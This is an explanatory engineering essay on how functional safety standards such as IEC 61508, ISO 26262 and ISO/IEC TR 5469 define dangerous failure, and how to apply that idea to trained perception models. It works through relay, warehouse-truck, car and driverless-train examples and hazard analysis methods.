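# Defining dangerous failure for an AI-enabled system

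## What engineers mean by a dangerous failure

In safety engineering, a dangerous failure is one that stops a safety function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work, so that people may be harmed. The term comes from functional safety, which deals with equipment that keeps other equipment from hurting people, such as a valve that shuts off gas to a burner or a circuit that stops a press when a hand reaches in. Engineers estimate how often dangerous failures happen, set limits on the rate, and use the result to argue that a machine is safe enough to run. Trained models now do some of this work, for instance by detecting a pedestrian so that a car can brake, and the people who build such systems have to decide which of a model's mistakes count as dangerous failures. The term was developed for hardware such as relays and valves, and it is easiest to learn from those examples.

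### From fault to injury

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on which several industries have based their own. Its fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report on AI and functional safety by IEC and its sister body ISO, repeats the definition of a safety function unchanged.

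In one example, a motor drives a saw blade behind a hinged guard. An electromagnetic switch called a relay controls the motor's power supply. While the guard is shut, current in the relay's coil holds two contacts together and the motor can run. When someone lifts the guard, the current stops, a spring pulls the contacts apart and the motor loses power. The turning blade is the hazard. The safety function is to cut power when the guard opens, and the designer has specified the safe state as a motor without power. A demand is an occasion when someone needs the safety function, which happens each time they lift the guard while the blade is turning.

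Suppose the contacts must part within 100 milliseconds. Over the years sparks pit the metal, and a relay that once took 20 milliseconds takes 60. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, would call this an error: performance has drifted from the correct value but still meets the requirement. Then one day the contacts weld together. That is the failure, an event at a point in time, in which the relay loses the ability to do what the design requires of it. From that moment the relay has a fault, a state that lasts until somebody replaces it. (Software engineers often put the three words in a different order.)

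Nobody notices the weld, because a separate switch starts and stops the saw in ordinary use. It is discovered only when an operator lifts the guard to clear a jam and the blade keeps turning. This is the hazardous event, and an injury may follow. But the operator may see the blade and step back, or may have pulled the plug first. In a note to its definition, the IEC says that the outcome depends on who or what is exposed and, if people are exposed, on whether they can escape.

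Anyone defining a dangerous failure must first settle what counts as harm, and the definition of harm in IEC 61508 has changed. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) uses the first edition, which counted damage to property only if it hurt somebody. It describes an Airbus A340 that overran the runway at Quito in 2007 and was scrapped. The overrun was an accident under American aviation rules but not a hazardous event under the first edition, because nobody was harmed. The 2010 wording lists property in its own right, so the same overrun would now count.

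### Dangerous and safe failures in IEC 61508

Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce the standard's definition of a dangerous failure, which applies to any element, subsystem or system that helps carry out the safety function. Under part (a), a failure is dangerous if it "prevents a safety function from operating when required", or causes a function that has to work continuously to fail, and the equipment enters a hazardous or potentially hazardous state. Under part (b), a failure is also dangerous if it "decreases the probability that the safety function operates correctly when required".

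A safe failure, by contrast, triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes that more likely, and so puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, a manufacturer's glossary, gives the same text for this definition.

The welded relay is a dangerous failure under limb (a). If the wire in the coil snaps instead, the contacts spring open and the motor stops halfway through a plank, which interrupts work but is a safe failure. Lundteigen and Rausand classify the failure modes of a shutdown valve in the same way. A valve that will not close, or that leaks once closed, has failed dangerously, while one that closes without a command, or will not open, has failed safely. They also label the valve's dangerous modes "undetected" because a valve has few ways to signal its own condition, so the fault, like the relay's weld, stays hidden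 until a test or a real demand.

Limb (b) matters when a system has redundancy. If two relays are wired in series, so that either can cut the power, and one welds shut, the guard still works but now depends on the other relay. The first weld therefore counts as dangerous, even though the operator is, for the moment, as safe from the blade as before. According to an American Petroleum Institute standard quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Dangerous Failures (or Unsafe Failures)*, one dangerous failure will usually not defeat a redundant system; where two of three channels must agree, it takes two such failures.

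Engineers find limb (b) hard to apply. *Safe vs Dangerous*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a circuit that fails dangerously if its only ground pin comes loose. Adding a second pin makes the circuit safer, but losing either pin now lowers the probability that the function works, so on a literal reading the second pin doubles the rate of dangerous failures. He also describes a gas sensor with a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2% that starts to read 1% low, which makes it slightly less likely to raise the alarm even though it is still within specification. He adds that the standard defines a failure as the termination of an ability, which leaves it unclear whether a mere drop in probability is a failure at all. He would prefer to delete limb (b) or make its purpose clear. Deletion seems too strong for work on a whole system, where a maintenance team would want a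 record that the first of two relays had welded. But the gas sensor example shows that a definition has to state how much loss of performance counts.

The 2010 edition also added two classes. A "no part" failure is the failure of a component that plays no part in the safety function, such as a lamp that lights the saw bench. A "no effect" failure is the failure of a component that plays a part in the function but has no direct effect on it. The Analog Devices engineer considers the boundary of this class debatable. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does not have this class, so a failure may be classed as safe under only one of the two standards.

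All of these labels depend on an item's function, not on its hardware alone. The oil and gas report ISO/TR 12489, as quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Dangerous Failure*, calls the concept irrelevant for an item on the shelf. If the relay controlled a cooling fan that must start when a furnace overheats, instead of the saw, contacts that stay open would be the dangerous mode, and contacts that weld shut would merely waste electricity. In Ladkin's car example, an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, but brakes that do nothing when the driver applies them are a dangerous failure. The same engine cutting out on a level crossing could be dangerous, so the definition should also include the circumstances.

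### The coming third edition

As of early October 2026, the 2010 edition is still current, but a new edition is close to publication. IEC circulated a draft of the new Part 4 in February under the old title (IEC, 2025). The draft's list of significant changes includes new definitions for classes of AI software and "various clarifications" of existing terms, but does not specifically mention "dangerous failure". According to IEC's project record, the final text of Part 4 reached the approval stage on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Anyone quoting the definition after that will need to check the wording again.

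The new edition will probably not settle the question for trained models. According to IEC's (2026) summary of the new Part 1, the scope now clarifies the position of artificial intelligence, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

### Neighbouring terms in machinery and aviation

Builders of industrial machines mostly meet the idea through ISO 13849-1. According to the German institute for occupational safety (IFA, 2017), this standard governs the design of the safety-related parts of machine controls. A technical paper by the automation firm Pilz, adapting the standard's definition, describes a dangerous failure as one that could put a unit into a hazardous condition or a malfunction. The standard uses the mean time to dangerous failure, which excludes failures that only stop production, to grade each channel of a control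 system as low (3 to 10 years), medium (10 to 30 years) or high (30 to 100 years).

Mean time to dangerous failure is an average across many units, so it is little help in predicting how long any one relay will last. If the saw's relay has a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years and the failure rate is constant, the chance that it fails dangerously in a given year is 1 − e^(−1/50), or about 2%. A factory with 200 such relays would have about four dangerous failures a year on average.

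In civil aviation, a "failure condition" is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard that one or more failures or errors caused or contributed to. Certification guidance grades these conditions by severity, up to "catastrophic". The term refers to the consequence for the whole aircraft, unlike the machinery term, which refers to the event in the equipment.

### Why a trained model strains the vocabulary

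The next example replaces the saw with a car that has automatic emergency braking. A trained model processes camera images to detect people, and the car brakes if a detected person is in its path. The safety function is to brake in time, and the demand is a person stepping into the car's path.

The first difficulty is that a machine-learning component can give a wrong answer without anything breaking. A detector that misses one pedestrian and finds the next a minute later is in the same physical condition both times, so there is no event like the weld and no fault for a mechanic to find. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) tries to keep the old terms. It defines an error as a wrong answer and a failure as the complete termination of the component's ability to perform its function as required. It then derives the probability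 of failure from the error rate measured on data and a generalization bound (a statistical upper limit on how often the model may be wrong on data it has never seen), and adds an allowance for breakdowns of the computer running the model.

The calculation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the definition well. A detector that misses one child in ten at dusk has never completely lost its ability to detect people, so someone who read "complete termination" literally would record no failures. Lundteigen and Rausand offer a reading that applies more widely, in which a function has also failed when its performance falls outside the requirement. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds, for example, has failed if it takes 16. On that reading, the braking function fails whenever the system does not detect a person in the car's path early enough for the car to stop.

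This only works if somebody has written the requirement down. The relay's requirement fits on one line, but no one can write one for the detector that states, in terms of pixels, what a person looks like, which is why a model is trained to do the job. The ISO and IEC report from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes machine-learning functions as driven less by specification and more by the data they learn from, and it lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of testing them. It also states that a model will be incorrect if its training data leave out important cases. A requirement that the car stop short of a person is much easier to write than a requirement on the model, which is a good reason to begin a definition at the level of the whole system.

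A wrong output may also do no harm. The detector may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, but the car still brakes. It may miss a person in one video frame out of thirty and detect them again before the braking logic needs the result. Neither error counts as a dangerous failure, though both lower the accuracy score. Missing a person for a full second at 50 km/h does count, because the car travels about 14 metres in that time. This failure is also harder to notice than the snapped coil, which stops the saw, because the rest of the car receives the same output as it would for an empty road.

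False alarms can also be dangerous failures. With the saw, a needless stop is a safe failure because a stopped saw hurts nobody. But a car that brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind it, may cause a collision. IEC's note on the safe state covers this, at least in principle, because it says that in some situations a safe state exists only while the equipment is under continuous control. This is true of an aircraft in flight and nearly true of a car in fast traffic. A team therefore has to assess both false alarms and misses in the conditions where the system will run, rather than assume that false alarms are safe and misses are dangerous.

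### Malfunction and insufficient performance

The first of these difficulties rests on a distinction between malfunction and insufficient performance, which the car industry covers in separate standards. A malfunction is a departure from the design, such as a camera losing its signal or a memory chip corrupting a number. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) summarizes the standard's purpose as reducing the risks from electrical and electronic faults to an acceptable level. Performance is insufficient when every part works as built but the result is still not good enough, for example because low sun washes out the image or the training data included hardly any people in wheelchairs. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases, and its 2022 edition has an annex on the implications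 for machine learning.

The saw can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned, because its designer chose the wrong safe state. A new relay may cut the power in 20 milliseconds, but the heavy blade coasts for eight seconds and the operator's hand reaches it in one. The designer chose "motor without power" as the safe state and should have chosen "blade at rest". Makers of motor drives already distinguish the two. In Schneider Electric's glossary, "safe torque off" removes the power that drives the motor and amounts to an uncontrolled stop, while the controlled form of "safe stop 1" slows the motor down first.

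Inadequate specification is already a recognised cause of systematic failure, the kind that results from a design mistake rather than wear. Lundteigen and Rausand list it as one, along with unforeseen conditions of use. An engineer trained on IEC 61508 might therefore object that no new category is needed here. The objection is fair for the saw, where a better specification would have fixed the problem, but weaker for the detector. The detector's builders may know that it will miss some people, have no way to write a specification that prevents this, and still put it on the road because it misses few enough.

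A dead camera and a detector that cannot cope with low sun are equally dangerous to the person in front of the car. A definition that covered only malfunctions, such as the dead camera, would leave out most of what a trained model gets wrong. Engineers still need to record the two causes separately because the remedies differ. Replacing the camera fixes the malfunction, but an identical detector would have the same trouble with low sun. That problem requires more training data, a second sensor, or a rule that the function is unavailable in those conditions. Hardware reliability figures don't measure this limitation, so the hardware may have a mean time to dangerous failure of a hundred years even if the detector misses somebody every sunny evening.

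## Describing the system and the conditions it works in

To judge whether a people detector's miss was dangerous, a team needs to know not only the detector's output but also how fast the machine was moving, who was in front of it, and whether anything else could have stopped it. The team's first task is to record these facts, before it discusses accuracy targets. This context record covers the system boundary, the role of the AI component, the operating conditions, the people exposed, the safe state, the time available to react, and the other barriers, which are technical or human measures that can stop an output error from causing harm.

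*Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop where researchers tried to define safety for AI systems. The participants did not find a single definition, but they agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. For instance, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but simple arithmetic about a moving vehicle leads to the same conclusion.

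### An invented example: the warehouse truck

The truck in this example and all its numbers are invented. It is driverless and carries pallets along aisles where people also work on foot. A trained model finds people in the images from a forward-facing camera, and the truck brakes if one of them is in its path. The truck travels at 2 m/s, a little faster than a brisk walk. The brakes take hold half a second after a person appears in the image. They then slow the truck by 1 m/s every second, because harder braking might throw the load.

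The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 2 m/s, the system travels 1 m before braking and 2 m while braking, a stopping distance of 3 m. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.5 m before braking and 0.5 m while braking, a stopping distance of 1 m. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a third because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

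Some versions of the truck also have a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and stops the truck when anything enters a set zone. The scanner does not use the camera or the model.

### The boundary and the AI component's role

To set the system boundary, the team lists everything that can change the outcome. For the truck, this includes the camera, the model and its version, the controller, the brakes, the warehouse software that sets speed limits, and the cleaner who wipes the lens. If the team leaves out the warehouse software, the logistics department might later raise the limit to 3 m/s to clear a backlog without telling the safety team, because the speed limit is documented as part of a different system. The stopping distance would then increase from 3 m to 6 m without the safety team knowing.

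The record should state which output of the AI component the rest of the system uses, what it uses that output for, and whether it acts on it without a person checking. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, classifies this role on a scale of "usage levels", which it offers as an example of how to classify AI.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Invented example on the truck |
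|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where the function can make decisions automatically | The camera alone decides whether to brake for people |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but with no automated decision-making, as in diagnostics | A model looks for dirt on the scanner's window and alerts staff |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An offline tool tunes the braking rules that the truck later follows |
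| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decision-making | A tool sorts test recordings for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The camera slows the truck early, and the scanner makes the emergency stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model counts pallets on an isolated computer |

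The choice between A1 and C deserves the most care, because the same camera and model can be at either level. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Whether the camera fits that description also depends on the scanner. If the purchasing department later drops the scanner to save money, the camera moves from C to A1, even though the model hasn't changed. Without a record of the camera's role, this change can go unnoticed until the camera fails to detect someone.

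A2 can also be misleading. A note in the technical report warns that the assessment may change with how important the diagnostic is. If staff stop inspecting the scanner's window because a model now does, a smear that the model misses can leave the scanner blind.

The usage level letters do not grade severity, since a toy train and an express train could both have AI at level A1. The technical report therefore combines the usage level with a technology class, which depends on how far existing functional safety standards can cover the AI. Those standards can fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification, and for Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product may contain several classes. The low-level software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class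 II or III. The scheme assumes that learning ends before release at every level except D, so the record should state whether the model continues to learn in service.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1, on requirements, was registered as a new project in May 2024. According to the German standards institute DIN, it will set requirements for matters such as terminology, processes and architectures, and engineers are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI describes the scope as unchanged from TR 5469. The latest dated step is for Part 3, the volume of examples, whose project page shows that comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft normally goes through at least one more ballot before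 publication. As of early October 2026, TR 5469 is still the sensible text to cite for the usage levels, but anyone citing it should first check each part of TS 22440, since the parts may move at different speeds and the levels may change.

### Conditions, people, safe state and time

Operating conditions are the limits within which the team claims the truck is safe. For the warehouse, they include the light level, the aisle widths, the blind corners, the slope of the floor and whether it may be wet. Each should have a number where possible, because some of them affect the stopping distance. If a wet floor halves the truck's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the truck needs 5 m instead of 3 m to stop from 2 m/s. The technical report also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in risk assessment, so the record should mention the shortcut that staff take through the truck aisle at lunchtime.

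Leaving an operating condition out of the system's description usually leads to a dispute. Suppose a team tests a camera system under warehouse lamps. Later, someone opens the loading doors at sunset, and the system misses a forklift driver on foot. The supplier argues that low sun was never part of the job, while the warehouse manager argues that it obviously was. Neither can show whether the miss was a failure of the specified function, because nobody wrote down whether the doors could be open.

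The entry on people exposed should record the number of staff, whether they stand, kneel or sit, what they wear, whether they know about the truck, and whether they can get out of its way. It should also cover visiting lorry drivers and night cleaners. If the team thinks only of order pickers in bright vests, its training and test images will probably show only them, and the gap may come to light only when the truck nearly hits an electrician kneeling in dark overalls. The number of trucks also matters, because forty trucks running the same model will all have trouble with the same electrician. Alur and colleagues make this point about road vehicles, where one bad driver causes less harm than a fleet whose shared decision-making AI has a problem.

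Stopping with the brakes on is a safe state for the truck in most of the warehouse, but a truck stopped across a fire exit is a new hazard, and so is one stopped on a ramp if its parking brake can't hold the load. The team should write down what the safe state is, where it applies, how long it lasts and who may restart the truck. Teams that leave this out tend to treat every false alarm as harmless, even though a false alarm can stop the truck in a dangerous place.

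If a person stands still at distance *D* in the truck's path, the model has (*D* − stopping distance) ÷ speed seconds to report them before it is too late to stop. At 2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 3 m, this reaction time is (10 − 3) ÷ 2 = 3.5 seconds for a person 10 m away and half a second for a person 4 m away. Teams that leave out the reaction time often judge the model one video frame at a time. They may then reject a model that loses people for a single frame, which is harmless at 10 m, and accept one that finds everybody but takes a second too long.

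For each of the other barriers, the record should state what it does, the conditions it works in, what it shares with the AI component and who maintains it. The laser scanner and the camera aren't fully independent, because both rely on the same brakes and both have a window that dust can cover. If the scanner's beam sweeps a plane 20 cm above the floor, it won't detect a picker leaning out from the first shelf, where a camera might help. A team that doesn't record these details may count the scanner as protection against camera misses that it can't catch.

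### The same missed detection in six situations

In each of the following situations the model makes the same error. It misses a person for one second and then detects them correctly.

| Situation | Time to spare before it is too late to stop | Result of the one-second miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person 10 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s | 3.5 s | Truck stops 5 m short |
| Person 4 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s | 0.5 s | Truck hits the person at about 1.4 m/s |
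| Person 4 m ahead, truck at 1 m/s | 3 s | Truck stops 2 m short |
| Person 2 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s | None | Truck hits the person at 2 m/s |
| Person 4 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s, scanner with a 3.5 m zone | 0.5 s for the camera | Scanner stops the truck 0.5 m short |
| Aisle closed to people | Not applicable | Nobody is there to miss |

At 10 m, the miss is only an output error. At 4 m and 2 m/s, it is a dangerous failure because the truck can no longer stop in time. Slowing the truck to 1 m/s makes the miss harmless again without changing the model. A team that can accept a slower truck may get more safety from a new speed limit than from months of retraining.

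The person who steps out 2 m ahead is a harder case. The truck needs 3 m to stop, so it would hit them at about 1.4 m/s even if the model detected them at once. The miss didn't cause the collision, but it raised the impact speed to 2 m/s. If the safety function is "stop before contact", no detector can perform it here, and the fault is a speed limit too high for a blind corner. If the function also includes reducing the force of an impact, the miss is a dangerous failure. The team has to decide which function it means and state it in the truck's written definition.

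With the scanner in place, nobody is hurt, but whether the camera's miss counts as a dangerous failure depends on what the team has claimed. If they rely on the camera and the scanner together, the miss is dangerous because it leaves only one of them working, as with the saw's two relays. If they designed the scanner to do the whole job, the camera is at usage level C, and its misses only mean that the scanner has to act more often. If 1,000 people step into the path each year and the camera fails to detect 1% of them in time, the scanner has to handle 10. An update that raises the miss rate to 5% increases that to 50.

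The scanner's zone also has to be long enough for the speed. Assuming the scanner has the same half-second delay and uses the same brakes, a 2 m zone is ample at 1 m/s but too short at 2 m/s, where a 3.5 m zone is enough. This is one way the barrier could be lost when the logistics department raises the speed limit.

While it works, a fence with locked gates keeps people out of the aisle, so the model does not have to find them, though it is no better at doing so. The exception is a technician who goes in to free a jammed pallet. If opening the gate cuts power to the trucks, the closed aisle remains a good barrier during repairs. If technicians can bypass the gate to keep the trucks running, the record should treat repair work as a separate situation in which people are exposed.

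### How a European rail project counts existing barriers

*Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), produced in a European research project on rail, examines which existing safety barriers still work when automatic train operation (ATO) replaces the driver. It covers trains with only an attendant on board and trains with no staff on board. Of the three modules analysed, one drives the train, one replaces the reactions of the driver and attendant when something goes wrong, and one exchanges data with the trackside. The study concerns automation in general rather than trained models, and it leaves the perception module to another team, but its treatment of barriers would apply equally well to a trained model.

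The analysts considered what would happen if each output of each function was missing, wrong, early, late or produced when it wasn't needed. They traced the effect from the function to the module and then to the train and the railway. The worst credible accident determined the initial limit on the failure rate, before any barriers were taken into account. The limit was 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for accidents that could kill many people, 10⁻⁷ for those that could kill at least one person, and looser for those that could only cause injuries. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means an average of one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running.

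They then relaxed the limit wherever they found an outside barrier that was fully independent of the three modules. Some barriers were technical, such as the automatic train protection that brakes a speeding train. Some were human, such as staff checking for passengers before a train goes out of service. Others were physical circumstances, such as level track, which keeps a train from rolling if its holding brake fails at a station. How far they relaxed the limit depended on the failure rate and the time between inspections for a technical barrier, and on the task, working conditions and stress for a human one.

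The results differ widely between functions. The function that works out the maximum authorised speed got "No Impact" in place of a limit because train protection independently enforces the speed, though Foreste and colleagues add that this protection depends on somebody having entered the right data. But the function that starts the door opening sequence stayed at 10⁻⁹. Existing controls keep the doors shut while the train is moving, but don't prevent them from opening at a standstill beyond the end of the platform. The barrier against that, a check of the train's alignment with the platform, had only been proposed, which may be why the limit stayed so strict.

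The passenger alarm is a barrier that depends on the driver, whom automation removes. Under the existing rules, an alarm produces a light and a sound in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge it within ten seconds. Without a driver, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the connection may not work everywhere along the line. If nobody answers, automatic braking could stop a burning train in a tunnel. Foreste and colleagues concluded that the barrier does not carry over directly to driverless trains, and they left the question open. A context record for a driverless train would need two entries corrected, because the barrier is gone and "stopped" is no longer always the safe state.

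The project's engineers also disagreed about what counts as a barrier. The safety team worried that the automation might demand too much traction, and proposed an independent control. The designers replied that the automation could take the type of freight into account. The safety team rejected this because knowing the type of freight doesn't help if the automation itself fails and demands too much traction. The same test is useful for AI components. A barrier against a wrong output must still work when the component produces one.

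Foreste and colleagues show how an incomplete description can hamper a hazard analysis. The specification explained how the functions worked but lacked detail on how railway staff would couple trains or handle emergencies, so the analysts could not properly identify the hazards of coupling. An earlier project had already found safety problems in a previous version of the specification. Its safety experts had little contact with the designers beyond handing over a list of hazards, and some of the problems remained in the later version. The analysis is also limited because its failure rates are targets, not measurements, and several barriers still needed the designers' agreement. Even so, it records which barriers exist and which are only proposed, and many context records would be better if they did the same.

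### Whether a component can be safe on its own

The same miss can be harmless or deadly, so a model's test results alone may reveal little about safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety can only be evaluated in a context of use, and that without one, claims about a component's safe performance are "merely technical artifice". (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a classifier separates two groups.) The paper attributes accidents to the way parts, people and organisations interact, and argues that they can happen even when every part meets its specification. A test of one part, however good, does not cover those interactions. The truck that hits a person 2 m away despite perfect detection is an example.

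Kroll and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example from aviation. Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year. Kroll and colleagues attribute much of this to business pressure, so missing context was not the only cause, but the case still shows that even a good record in real service may not transfer to another machine.

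Suppliers can reply that they have to build a component before they know where it will go. A company that sells person detectors can't wait for every warehouse to write its context record. The car industry handles this through ISO 26262, which allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context" against assumed requirements. The company that installs it must then check that the assumptions hold. Some parts need very few assumptions. For example, the software libraries that TR 5469 puts in Class I do the same arithmetic in a truck as in a train, so it would be wasteful to review them from scratch each time.

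The reply is sound, and it is consistent with Kroll and colleagues, who call component testing necessary but insufficient. Test results are useful to a buyer if the supplier states the conditions behind them. The warehouse team can do little with "finds 99% of people", but they can compare "finds 99% of standing adults between 2 m and 8 m away, within 0.2 seconds, under normal indoor lighting" with their own record. They would see that the range is enough even for a truck at 3 m/s, and that the supplier has not tested the system on kneeling people or at the loading doors at sunset. They could then test those cases themselves or keep the truck out of those situations.

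Suppliers find it harder to list their assumptions about a system's use as the range of possible uses grows. The supplier of a system that detects people in front of a truck can guess most of what a buyer will need, because the system faces a limited range of situations. The supplier of a general-purpose model that may draft emails in one company and advise on drug doses in another can't list assumptions in the same detail. The company that installs the model then has to write more of the context record, even though it usually knows the least about how the supplier trained the model.

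## Tracing a hazard back to the AI outputs that can cause it

Once a team has written the context record, it can list the model errors that can lead to a hazard in the recorded conditions. The team can start with a hazard and work down through the system to the outputs that could cause it, or suppose that an output is wrong in some way and trace the effect upwards.

### Working down from the hazard

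For the invented warehouse truck, the top-down route has four steps:

1. The hazard is a truck moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance.
2. The unsafe action is that the controller does not brake, brakes too late or too gently, or releases the brakes too soon.
3. The erroneous input to that action is the controller's list of objects, which has no person in the truck's path or has them further away than they are.
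4. The output error is that the model misses the person, reports them late, places them beside the path or overstates their distance.

At each step, the engineers look only for causes of the step above, which keeps the list short. The list leaves out mistaking a blue jacket for a green one, because the controller doesn't use colour.

Working down from the hazard also shows how large an error must be to cause it. Suppose the controller brakes only when the reported distance falls to 3.5 m, so that the truck doesn't stop for people far down the aisle. The truck needs 3 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the model can overstate the distance by up to half a metre and the truck will still stop in time. If the model overstates it by 1 m, the person is only 2.5 m away when the truck starts to react, and the truck hits them at 1 m/s.

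Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, analysed a car approaching a stationary vehicle this way. The car starts at 15 m/s and plans to brake gently and stop 5 m behind the vehicle. They first checked that the plan was safe if everything worked. Then they looked for deviations from it, using words such as "no", "less" and "more", and studied "no braking" in detail. In this case, something interrupts the braking, and the car then has to brake harder to make up for it. In their model, interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. Beyond that, the worst possible impact speed rises with the total, reaching 5.3 m/s at 2.29 seconds and 10.3 m/s at 3.57 seconds. If the total exceeds 3.57 seconds, a crash may fall into the highest of four severity classes.

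The timing of the interruptions matters as well as their total length. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and so did a single, badly timed one of 2.39 seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore treat a total as hazardous if interruptions of that total length could be timed in any way that causes a collision. This counts some harmless cases as dangerous but misses none that are.

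They then worked back through the software. The tracker keeps a record of each object from one frame to the next, and the planner stops braking if the tracker no longer reports a vehicle. The tracker drops a vehicle when the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. It can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. At ten frames per second, the detector therefore has to miss the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames of the longest approach before a collision is possible. This calculation assumes perfect measurements of distance and speed and no reaction delay, so a real car would probably tolerate fewer misses.

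Engineers can trace the hazard back only as far as the detector. They can read the rules that the planner and tracker follow, but nobody can list the images that will make the detector's neural network miss a car. From there, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose using tests to estimate how often the hazardous pattern of misses occurs with different vehicles, poses, road layouts and weather.

### Working up from each output

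The bottom-up route can borrow from HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), HAZOP dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. A group of engineers combines each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late", and discusses what would happen. Foreste and colleagues did much the same for the automatic train. For the warehouse truck, travelling at 2 m/s without a scanner, the results might include these:

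| Guide word | Model output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No report of a person 4 m ahead for one second | The truck hits them at about 1.4 m/s |
| Late | First report of the same person after 0.4 seconds | The truck stops 0.2 m short |
| Wrong place | A person in the path appears beside it | The truck does not brake |
| Wrong class | A person appears as a pallet | The truck may stop as it would for any obstacle, or may drive its forks towards them to pick them up |
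| Extra | A shadow on the ramp appears as a person | The truck stops on the ramp, where its parking brake may not hold the load |

The last two rows are easy to miss when working down from a list of hazards. On the ramp, the hazard is a truck that rolls away, and a team that has listed only collisions with people in front of the truck has no reason to consider it. False alarms often create hazards that teams overlook, and *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) also warns that they can cause rear-end collisions.

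Guide words can also help analysts find causes that arise before the AI produces an output. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies them to the model's development as well as its outputs. Under "attacked", the analysts consider what happens if someone contaminates the data during collection. Under "no localisation", they consider mismatched hardware causing a vehicle to lose its estimate of its own position. The paper acknowledges that the choice of guide words is "quite subjective", so two competent teams may produce different lists.

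The number of cases is a larger practical problem. If the truck's model reports whether a person is present, where they are and what class of object they are, five guide words, three outputs and the six situations in the previous section give 90 combinations. Pairs of errors add thousands more. The HAZOP–UML paper warns about this rapid growth, and about how much success depends on the analysts' ability and how well they work together. The team can't shorten the work much by dropping the situations, because the effect of an error depends on them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates perception failures in different braking states and finds that road conditions change how much the failures affect safety.

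A table of single deviations also tends to miss errors that are harmless alone but dangerous in a series. The top-down route finds these more easily because it starts from a length of time without braking. But it finds causes only for hazards already listed, whereas the bottom-up route can reveal a new hazard, such as the truck on the ramp.

A team that has done both can compare the lists. Each error on the bottom-up list should either be linked to a listed hazard or have a note explaining why it is harmless. If an error leads to injury but isn't linked to any listed hazard, the hazard list is incomplete. If a hazard has no output errors linked to it, the team should check whether it has missed some or whether the hazard can arise even when the model's output is correct.

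### When later processing doesn't catch the error

An output error on either list may not lead to an unsafe action, because other software processes the output before the machine acts. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how such an error arises and can lead to a failure. Gaps in the training data or limits in the model's design leave the model with insufficiencies. A particular input, called the triggering condition, exposes one of them, and the model produces an erroneous output. Post-processing may then discard the output because the input was too unfamiliar, compare it with a second calculation, or check whether a pedestrian could move at the speed it implies. A safety-related failure occurs when post-processing does not compensate enough for the error, so that an unsafe action can follow.

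On the truck, the insufficiency might be a lack of kneeling people in the training images, and the triggering condition might be an electrician who kneels to reach a socket. If the model misses her for three frames and a tracker carries her last known position forward, no failure occurs. The miss becomes a failure if it lasts so long that the tracker drops her and the truck can no longer stop in time. Removing the tracker to save computing time would turn some harmless misses into failures, even if the model stayed the same. The team's list should therefore name the post-processing it relies on.

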